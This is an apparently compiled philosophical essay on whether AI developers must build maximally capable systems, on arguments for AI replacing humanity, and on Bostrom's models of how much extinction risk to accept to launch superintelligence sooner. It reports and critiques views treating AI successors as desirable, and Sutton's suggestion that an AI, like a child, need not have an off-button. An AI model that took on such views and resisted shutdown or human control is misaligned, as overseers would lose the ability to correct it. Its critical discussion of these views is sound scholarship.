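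In the same paper Sinclair suggests, more radically, that it also matters whether the person who could help has really registered someone's plight. He imagines a cyclist who doesn't notice a child about to fall into a river. The cyclist has warned the authorities for years that such an accident was inevitable, but Sinclair thinks this still isn't the kind of wrong committed by someone who watches a child drown. Most donors know about distant poverty only in this general way, and a laboratory may know nothing about the 5,000 people except their number.

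This is less convincing for a laboratory than for a donor. Sinclair accepts that a parent who never checks on a child in the bath is negligent, because people expect parents to pay attention. We can reasonably expect the same attention from a company that has taken on the job of building medical systems.

His objection to the presumption, however, is good. The 5,000 patients still have a claim to help if helping them requires no sacrifice, but that falls well short of a general duty to make systems as capable as possible.

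### Where the duty lapses

Suppose that p is zero, that the two systems require the same money and effort, and that the maximal system would save the same 25,000 people a year as the limited one and 5,000 others. The conditional duty then applies. If the laboratory builds the limited system, it lets 5,000 people a year die and gains nothing by doing so. Changing any of these conditions can remove the duty.

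**Extra expense.** A trivial extra sacrifice doesn't justify choosing the lesser option. Pummer changes the train case so that saving the hundred means losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, while saving the one means losing only an arm, and it still seems wrong to save the one. He finds the principle less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows. So an extra day of paperwork wouldn't excuse the laboratory for building the limited system, but it may have a good excuse if the maximal system would double a budget of $1 billion. In terms of Muñoz's weights, the saving might give the limited system a prerogative of 6, bringing its total to 11, so the maximal system's 10 would no longer make building the limited one wrong. If spending the second billion on vaccines would save 10,000 people a year, building the limited system and paying for the vaccines would do more good than building the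 maximal system, at the same cost.

**Extra risk.** Pummer notes that his argument works equally well if "good" means expected good. Over one year of use, the maximal system's advantage falls to 1,000 lives at a p of one in 25,000 and disappears at one in 20,000. Costless Good may stop applying before the advantage disappears, because it applies only when one option is much better than the other. If p is higher than one in 20,000, the limited system does more expected good for the same cost, and Costless Good forbids the laboratory to build the maximal one.

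**Extra harm to third parties.** Nobody outside the collapsing building gets hurt when the passer-by saves both children. Pummer assumes throughout that the options he compares cause no harm and infringe no rights, and Costless Rescue has a similar condition. If the maximal system would injure bystanders who haven't agreed to it, these principles don't require the laboratory to build it, even if it would save more people than it injured. Building it might still be permissible, but that needs a separate argument. The same applies when p is very small, if imposing even a tiny risk of death on 100 million people infringes their rights.

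A laboratory that is going to harm people anyway doesn't automatically have to make up for it by building the better system. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer imagine two buttons, each of which would destroy Alice's legs. One would also destroy the legs of the person pressing it, but save Betty's life. Pressing either button is wrong, but they argue that being about to press one doesn't give someone a duty to sacrifice their own legs for Betty.

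Even without extra expense, risk or harm, there may be no single best system to build. Pummer allows that a choice may have no best option, only several that are about equally good or hard to compare. A system that is better at detecting cancer and one that is better at designing malaria drugs might be two such options. The laboratory could then build either, but not a third system that was clearly worse than both and cost just as much.

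The argument from Horton's case therefore supports a duty not to impose pointless limits, which leave people worse off without achieving anything that matters. A laboratory can justify a limit by showing that it saves substantial money or avoids a real danger. Someone defending a duty to build the most capable system possible would have to show that no limit does either, which is very hard to believe of a system at the edge of what its makers know how to build.

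## Do creators owe it to the system, or to the future, to make it more capable?

Patients who would benefit from a more capable system already exist, and they can complain if a laboratory holds it back for no good reason. The system might also have a complaint if its life can go well or badly and its makers made it less capable than they could have. People who think the future should contain the best possible minds might object on the future's behalf. Philosophers of religion have considered such complaints for centuries while debating whether a perfectly good God would have to create the best of all possible worlds.

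### Must a good creator make the best?

Leibniz thought that a perfectly good God must create the best possible world. The American philosopher Robert Adams, in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), argued that such a God could create a lesser one. He assumed for the sake of argument that there is a best possible world, and he set aside utilitarianism, which requires everyone to bring about the best outcome they can. He then saw only two possible reasons why God would have to create the best world. Creating a lesser one might wrong somebody or be unkind to them, or it might show a defect in God's character.

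Adams argued that God wouldn't wrong the inhabitants of the best world by creating a different one, because "a being who never exists is not wronged by not being created". He said we have obligations to future generations only because they may well exist and our actions would then wrong them, and that we don't owe them their existence.

The creatures God does make have no complaint either, provided that their lives are worth living and they wouldn't have existed in the best world. One of them might object that God should never create anyone who would have been happier in some other world. Adams supposed that only the best world would satisfy this rule. If God had followed it, God would have created the best world, and the objector would never have existed.

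If the laboratory's systems can have lives of their own, the same reasoning applies to them. Building the limited system doesn't wrong the maximal one, because the maximal one never exists. If the limited system's life is pleasant, it can't complain that the laboratory should have built the maximal system instead, because that system would have been someone else.

This depends on the two systems being different individuals. Adams contrasted two cases. A child conceived with different genes is a different person from the child the parents might have had. A child injured in the womb could have been healthy, and has a better claim to be a victim. Removing abilities from a finished, conscious system is more like the injury. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, reports that Michael Levine found Adams's criterion of identity stipulative and counterintuitive. The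 criterion is even harder to apply to software, because nobody has a settled test for whether a retrained model is the same individual as before.

Adams disagreed with Plato, who thought that only a character flaw such as envy could lead a creator to make less than the best. He argued that a creator might act from grace, a disposition to love people without worrying about whether someone else would deserve it more. A gracious God might create and love human beings while knowing that more excellent creatures were possible.

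### Goldfish and superhuman children

Other people raised the hardest case for Adams, in which a couple want a child with a severe intellectual disability and take a drug to cause it. They care for the child devotedly and at their own expense, and the child is happy on the whole. Nearly everyone thinks the couple did something wrong. Adams agreed, but he denied that they had wronged the child, who could not have existed without the disability.

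One might explain what they did wrong by a general principle that nobody should knowingly create a being less excellent than one they could have created instead. If more capable systems are more excellent, that principle would forbid the laboratory from building the limited system.

Adams's first counterexample is a man who breeds goldfish. Adams thought the man does nothing wrong, even though he could have bred dogs, which are more intelligent and capable of greater satisfactions. In the second, a drug would give a couple's child vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. Adams thought the couple could turn it down and have an ordinary child without being at fault, though he expected some people to disagree. He proposed a narrower principle, that human beings should not knowingly produce children who are notably deficient compared with normal humans.

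The goldfish example is convincing, and most software is more like a goldfish than a child. Someone who writes a chess program does nothing wrong by not attempting something cleverer. Adams's narrower principle gives no guidance about machines, because there is no normal machine to compare them with. He also based it on God's purposes for human life, so readers who don't share his religion need another explanation of what the couple did wrong.

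Critics have mostly attacked Adams's appeal to grace. In *A morally unsurpassable God must create the best* (2004), Erik Wielenberg argued that grace does not free God from having to create the best. As Kraay explains the objection, a God who chose a lesser world might be gracious but would lack another virtue, the disposition to pursue valuable things in proportion to their value. William Rowe allowed that God might have no duty to create the best world, but held in *Can God be Free?* (2002) that a perfect being would create it anyway, perhaps as a supererogatory act.

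Chris Tucker has suggested a defence of Adams's view. Parents may favour their own children even when they could do more good elsewhere, so perhaps God may favour certain creatures because of a special connection with them. Kraay replies that before creation there is nobody for God to have a connection with. Even if God could be connected to possible people, he would be equally responsible for the existence of whichever ones he chose, and believers usually hold that he loves everyone equally.

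Most of these objections rely on God's perfection, and human builders can avoid doing wrong without being perfect. Kraay's reply to Tucker even helps human builders, because a laboratory's patients and neighbours already exist and have claims on it when it decides what to make. The laboratory may therefore have reasons for choosing a less capable system that God would not have before creating anything. Wielenberg's objection applies better to humans, because makers who didn't care whether a mind they were creating would have a tolerable or a wonderful life would be lacking something, even if they wronged nobody.

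### When every option could be better

Adams himself saw no good reason to believe there is a best possible world. If every world could be improved, it isn't obvious what a good creator should do. Rowe thought that in this situation no God could have created anything. He relied on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. Whatever world God created, there would be a better one, so a morally better creator would be possible, which contradicts the idea that God is the best possible being.

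*Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds* (Kraay, 2008) reports that Rowe also accused his opponents of inconsistency. He argued that many theists accept the principle when they say that God must create the best world if there is one, but reject it if there is no best world.

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder, in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, answered Rowe with a story about an all-powerful, all-knowing creator called Jove. Jove numbers the good worlds in order of value, lets a randomising device choose one, and gets number 777. Another creator, Juno, does the same and gets number 999. Her world is better, but only by luck, so she is no better than Jove.

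Rowe agreed about Juno but not about a third creator, Thor, who ends up with world number 888. In Rowe's version of the story, Thor won't accept any world numbered 800 or below while he can create a better one. Rowe judged Thor morally better than Jove because Thor has higher standards. A creator with even higher standards would be better than Thor, and so on without end.

Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, rejects Rowe's principle with a story about a devoted mother. The Devil tells her to choose any probability greater than zero that her son will come to a bad end. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller number, but van Inwagen argues that this has no bearing on whether she is a perfect mother.

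He is right that Susan can't be at fault merely because a smaller number was available, but she would be a terrible mother if she picked one in two. Rowe's story about Thor shows that creators can set their standards too low even when there is no highest standard to meet. Satisficing seems unavoidable here, since anyone who insisted on the best would search forever.

The laboratory is in a slightly different position, because at any given time there is a most capable system that it knows how to build. But it will probably learn how to build a better one each year. If it had a duty to create the best system it could ever build, it might have to keep waiting and never build anything. Someone who defends a duty to maximise therefore needs a criterion besides capability for when the laboratory should stop improving the system and start using it.

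### The best chance of the best life

Savulescu has defended procreative beneficence, a principle much closer to the general one that Adams rejected. According to Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children*, people who have decided to have a child and can select among possible children have "a significant moral reason" to select one whose life they can expect to go at least as well as any of the others. As *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children* points out, the principle leaves open whether to have a child at all, so it is conditional, like the duty to save both children in the collapsing building.

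The principle is also weaker than its critics often assume. In *Understanding procreative beneficence*, Savulescu and Kahane deny that it is an absolute obligation and compare it to the claim that you should give your child the best education. Parents can have stronger reasons to do something else. They think the best objections are that the principle requires a conception of human well-being and that it relies on impersonal reasons. Selecting a child does not make that child better off, because the child would otherwise not have existed. So Savulescu and Kahane can agree with Adams that parents wrong nobody by choosing a child who will have a less good life, and still hold that the parents had a reason to choose differently.

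The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to machines in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001). He wrote that creators have a pro tanto reason to create the being whose life would be most worth living, out of all those they could create. If two possible beings would bring the same benefits and disadvantages to the creator and everyone else, the creator ought to choose the one with the better prospects.

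Bostrom's other principles limit this one. A mind's moral status does not depend on whether it runs on silicon or brain tissue, or on whether somebody designed it, and creators must make fair provision for the minds they bring into existence. But the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and nobody should create a being they expect to harm those interests. Creators also share responsibility for what their creations do, to the extent that they control how those creations turn out. A laboratory that built the most capable system it could for the system's own sake would therefore still share responsibility for any people the system killed.

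Procreative beneficence and Bostrom's version of it both concern how well a life goes, which is different from capability. Even for humans, the connection between the two is disputed. Carter and Gordon argued that Savulescu had not shown that intelligence promotes well-being. *Procreative beneficence, intelligence, and the optimisation problem* replies that higher intelligence is likely to contribute to well-being on most plausible accounts of it.

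It is reasonable to think that greater intelligence benefits people, who can use it to avoid danger, earn a living and carry out their plans. The benefit to a machine is much less clear, because a system that can do a wider range of harder tasks may simply get more work, and nobody knows whether it would enjoy doing it. Adams mentioned a possible creature of very low intelligence that was highly specialised for enjoying tastes and smells. Such a creature might have a pleasant life without completing any tasks.

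*From Abstinence to Assistance* reports Alan Holland's objection that procreative beneficence depends on a particular conception of the good life, and that other conceptions deserve attention. People who disagree about this can draw on long experience of human lives, but they have no experience of being a machine. Bostrom's principle gives the laboratory a reason to build the limited system if that system would have the happier existence, but no reason to prefer either system if neither can feel anything.

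### Replacing humanity with better lives

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* takes concern for how lives go much further, arguing that humanity should arrange its own extinction and devote its resources to artificial minds once such minds could have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, and that leaving out human failings such as ageing and cruelty will be comparatively easy.

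Shiller starts from a widely shared belief about global warming, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changed which people came to exist. He infers that we should likewise make future generations much better off when we can do so by sacrificing comparatively little. He thinks the distinction between a duty not to harm and a duty to benefit doesn't hold here, because if our choices determine who will exist, they don't raise or lower any particular future person's well-being. A rule against lowering future well-being can then only be a rule against choosing a worse future over a better one, and on his view the better one would have artificial minds with excellent lives.

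Shiller claims that replacing humanity with artificial progeny would be "the good and decent thing for us to do", but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He rules out forcing this on anyone and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

Shiller also considers several objections. If struggle and imperfection make a life better, designers could give artificial minds the right amount of both. Medicine might instead improve human beings, but he expects that to be harder than starting from scratch, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If human beings add valuable diversity to the world, a few small communities would preserve it.

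The argument is ingenious, but "comparatively low cost" understates the loss. Many people want children and grandchildren and would regard the end of humanity as terrible, however comfortable the last generation was. Shiller compares such attachments to bias in favour of one's own race or sex, but the comparison is unfair because racial bias leads people to treat others badly. A couple who have a baby instead of building a machine don't mistreat any machine, since, as Adams argued, a being that never exists has no complaint.

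Shiller acknowledges that readers may respond to the argument by rejecting one of its assumptions. Even readers who accept them all have no reason to want the most capable successors possible. He would choose artificial minds for their well-being, so a brilliant but miserable one would be a poor replacement for anyone.

### AI as humanity's successor

Other advocates of replacement have put more weight on intelligence itself. Hugo de Garis, who designed "artificial brains" at Utah State University, predicted that humanity would split over whether to build machines trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) calls these machines "artilects". Their supporters, the Cosmists, would see building them as humanity's destiny, and stopping at the human level as a "cosmic tragedy". Their opponents, the Terrans, would reply that the only way to be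 certain artilects won't exterminate us is never to build them. De Garis considered building such minds a magnificent goal, but some of the possible consequences terrified him.

Some people who work on AI now hold similar views. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised it, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further and feel bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella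 replied that most people in the room disagreed.

Some advocates appeal to evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that at a party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". But a step can be natural without being desirable, since evolution also produces parasites. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, has compared AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Parents wouldn't, but no child could wipe out humanity, as an AI might, and parents still restrain children who endanger others.

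The Cosmists' case depends on treating intelligence as valuable in itself. Faggella's own argument doesn't support that premise, because the flame he wants to preserve is consciousness, and a system could complete very difficult tasks without being conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* makes a similar point about curiosity and art. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might have no interest in music. The essay is more open to AIs as successors if they are conscious, are clearly distinct individuals and care about things like music.

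Vox makes a different objection, that value is "always value to someone" and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to people who talk as if the universe itself wanted more intelligence, but a weaker one to Shiller, because conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves too.

Uncertainty about machine consciousness is a more serious problem for Shiller, who concedes that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created artificial minds. If people handed the world over to machines that felt nothing, every human life would end and no other life would take its place. On the impersonal view, which counts the good of all possible future people, that is a strong reason for caution, since a society that waits can still create successors later.

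On both Adams's view and Bostrom's, existing people also have claims that possible successors lack. Shiller's proposal depends on the present generation accepting it and living out their lives in comfort, so it does not permit a laboratory to build a system that might kill 100 million of them.

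## How much risk is worth taking to have the benefits sooner?

Over one year of use, the laboratory's maximal system does more expected good than the limited one only if p is below one in 20,000. Over ten years, the maximal system would save 300,000 people compared with building nothing. With 100 million lives at stake, that gain equals the expected deaths at a p of 0.3%. But the limited system would save 250,000 of those people, so the maximal system saves only 50,000 more, and the break-even p falls to 0.05%. At a p of 0.1%, the maximal system is much better than building nothing but worse than building the limited system.

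The break-even figure rises the longer people use the system, because in this example the catastrophe can happen only once, while the benefits arrive every year. Over a century, it would be 0.5% compared with using the limited system. But the laboratory can't fairly count a century of benefits if it could finish a safer version next year. If the limited system is already in use, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than one in 20,000. If nothing is in use, six times as many people die because of the delay, so p has to fall by six times as much to justify it.

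### Where the 97% comes from

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Around 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. He leaves the impersonal view for later work.

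His first model allows only two choices, launching immediately and never launching. It uses these symbols:

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
- m0 is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence.
- m1 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch.
- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and after a successful launch.

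If the yearly risk of death never changes, average remaining life is one divided by that risk. A risk of 1 in 40, for example, gives 40 years. Without superintelligence, people can therefore expect q0/m0 years, weighted by quality. A launch gives them q1/m1 such years with probability 1 − x, and nothing with probability x. It raises their expected total if:

(1 − x) · q1/m1 > q0/m0

Dividing both sides by q1/m1 and rearranging gives the cut-off:

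x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

Bostrom puts average remaining life today at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives some 1,400 years. If those years are no better than present ones, x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If people gain only 20 years, x must be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Better years raise both figures:

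| Remaining life without and with superintelligence | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97% comes almost entirely from assuming that people would live 35 times as long. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom said the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable.

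### If people already lived longer

The formula assumes that people would have 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a limited system had already raised that to 1,000 years, the cut-off for going on to a superintelligence that offers 1,400 would be 1 − 1,000/1,400, or about 29%. If the limited system had raised it only to 60 years, the cut-off would still be about 96%. So a limited system greatly weakens the case for the maximal one only if it delivers much of the same benefit. Whether it can do so depends on which benefits require the maximal system.

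Bostrom writes that effective anti-ageing treatments, perhaps from specialised AI, could justify a considerably longer delay in launching superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years.

A commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he never estimates how likely longevity treatments are, though he models the progress of safety research in detail. This is a good criticism. Bostrom replied to a related comment that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. If so, people have a reason to build that AI first and see what it achieves.

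### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. In Bostrom's second model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed fraction g each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Call the risk from a launch today x0, and let r = −ln(1 − g), which expresses the yearly reduction as a continuous rate. After t years the risk is x0·e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining life is:

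E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − x0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) · ln[x0 · (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

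The formula is easier to understand as a rule about risk. However dangerous the system is at first, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If the risk starts below that level, waiting only shortens people's lives. Here are the thresholds for several rates of progress, with the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
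|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the last entry in the first row. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If researchers cut it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it only to 19.8%, and about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. If they cut it by 99% a year, it falls to about 0.5% within ten months, and waiting longer would gain little. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

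People who consulted the model every year would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk is lower each year and the remaining wait is therefore shorter. One forum commenter worried that they would, mistakenly thinking the recommended wait would be three years every time.

The thresholds themselves are more troubling. When safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. The threshold also depends heavily on how long people would live otherwise. If a limited system already gave them 1,000 years, their yearly risk of death (m0) would be 0.001, and the threshold would fall to about 0.27%. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would then grow from eight months to about 41 years. Launching today would still be better than never launching, because 20% is below the 29% cut-off, but waiting would be much better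 than either.

### Impatience and fear of losing

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, discounting increases the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years for someone who faces a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year.

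Impatience can also favour haste if a successful launch would make life much better, because people who discount the future want the improvement soon. When life after the launch is twice as good, the same person with the same 3% discount rate should launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the best wait is 6.7 years, and raising the discount rate to 5% shortens the wait to 5.7 years.

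Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. Few would toss a coin that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. He models this by counting each extra year of life as worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. With the 3% discount rate and the better quality of life, this lengthens the wait to 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20%, and to 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. In the second case, the risk at launch would still be about 21%.

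Those studies measured how people value ordinary lifespans, so their estimates are weak evidence of what people would accept when the stakes are 1,400-year lives and human extinction.

### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more once they have the actual system and can test it under controlled conditions, so he divides the wait into two phases: the time until a system is ready to launch and any deliberate pause after that.

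In his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% for the next year, which removes almost half of the risk in about sixteen months. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

Suppose the system is five years away and safety work meanwhile cuts the risk by 10% a year. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months. At 50% it is 1.3 years, and at 95% it is 4.5 years. If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": with a 20% initial risk, they should have it ready immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

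The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, but he chose its size and timing as an illustration and didn't measure them. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from theory, but they could also learn a lot from less capable systems. Owners of a finished system may find it very hard to leave it unused for a year. If they would release it at once, hurrying to build it gives up safety work without gaining a pause.

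Bostrom also models safety tests, because developers won't know the true risk. At first, they believe the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They run a new test each time safety work lowers the risk by another 20%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers can launch sooner if a system keeps passing. The tests help only if developers are willing to stop a launch when a system fails.

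*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says its models don't settle what governments should do. A pause could come too early, making people less willing to stop later when it matters. It could exempt the military or become permanent. It could also create an overhang, in which computing power and methods improve while nobody uses them to train new systems, and capability jumps suddenly when the pause ends. The paper finds it less worrying if a developer that is ahead of its rivals uses part of its lead for extra safety work. A commenter on the paper objected that many of these are problems with failed pauses and don't count against a successful one. That's true, but people deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail.

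### Who gains and who dies

People vary widely around the average of 40 years. An ill 85-year-old can't wait ten years for a safer system, but a healthy child can. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, the best launch date is therefore earlier than in his main models.

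Bostrom uses an example to answer the possible objection that the old have already had their share of life. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to it merely because they have lived fewer years so far.

He takes the "full cup" view more seriously. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. On this view the best wait would be significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose most of a normal life. He rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds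 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but the researchers didn't ask the patients whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

The argument from priority also depends on the old, sick and poor receiving the treatment. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and by the formula in Bostrom's paper the highest tolerable risk would be about one in 80,000. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would receive the benefits, though these can change the tolerable risk more than any discount rate.

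Another commenter noticed that the formula treats two launches as equal. One has a 97% chance of killing everybody. The other certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the commenter argued that the first is worse because it will probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even when the total expected years are the same, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes. He is right that the totals leave out these considerations, but that also limits what a total of expected years can justify.

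The forum user cousin_it raised the possibility that a small group could control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The basic formula leaves out outcomes worse than death because it gives every failure a value of zero. If a failed launch instead led to 1,400 years as bad as the successful ones would be good, the cut-off for acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

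### What people want

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes Bostrom's paper for measuring people's well-being and largely ignoring their preferences. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

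Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers people who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. But grandchildren also care about their grandparents, who need an earlier launch, and Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. When Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion of the paper that its surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences, Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision.

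That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the wording. Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while leaving himself room to say that he was only exploring one moral view. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in much the same way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The paper warns that it doesn't support particular policies, but it also states, without a similar caveat, that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

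### People who don't exist yet

The forum user habryka objected most strongly to leaving out future people. He compared the paper's starting point to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of living forever.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that governments do plan for climate change and nuclear waste storage, and that few politicians would be indifferent if everyone became infertile. Both can be right, since someone can care much less about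 future people than about present ones and still think extinction is a terrible loss.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the timing a great deal. The reader who rebuilt the model assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120.

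Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view and argued that advanced technology could sustain an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so every year of delay is an extremely large loss. He still concluded that standard utilitarians should make development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, delaying it by a year would lose one billionth of the total, while raising the chance that it happens at all by one percentage point would gain one hundredth. That percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

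Even on this view, safety doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. In a timing model that Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as another year of waiting would add from other dangers. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of what remains. The best wait is then about 29 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%.

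The two views therefore disagree mainly about how much deaths matter while people wait for the benefits. On the person-affecting view, every death is a loss, and about 2.5% of people die each year. On the impersonal view, those deaths matter far less because other people will be born. Someone who finds that conclusion callous, but also finds a 19% risk of extinction reckless, probably needs to give some weight to both views.

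### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but the benefit in his basic model is higher income rather than longer life. In the model, AI makes the economy grow faster but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society decides how many years to run AI before stopping for good, and keeps the income it gained.

In Jones's leading example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further income. The best time to stop using the AI is when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

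How soon that happens depends on how quickly the well-being gained from extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be about 55 times as high, and the total chance of extinction about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

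Both assumptions about money are common in economics, so it is hard to put much trust in either figure. Longer lives affect the tolerable risk more than wealth does. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's work rises greatly once AI can also reduce mortality. Someone with plenty of money may have little use for more, but would still very much like another 20 years of healthy life.

Jones's basic model has no safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, so a pause achieves nothing unless it is permanent. The model also assumes that people can stop using AI whenever they choose and keep everything it has given them. If a powerful system were hard to switch off, they would have to make that choice before they became rich, when a year of growth still seems worth more than it would later.

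### Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer

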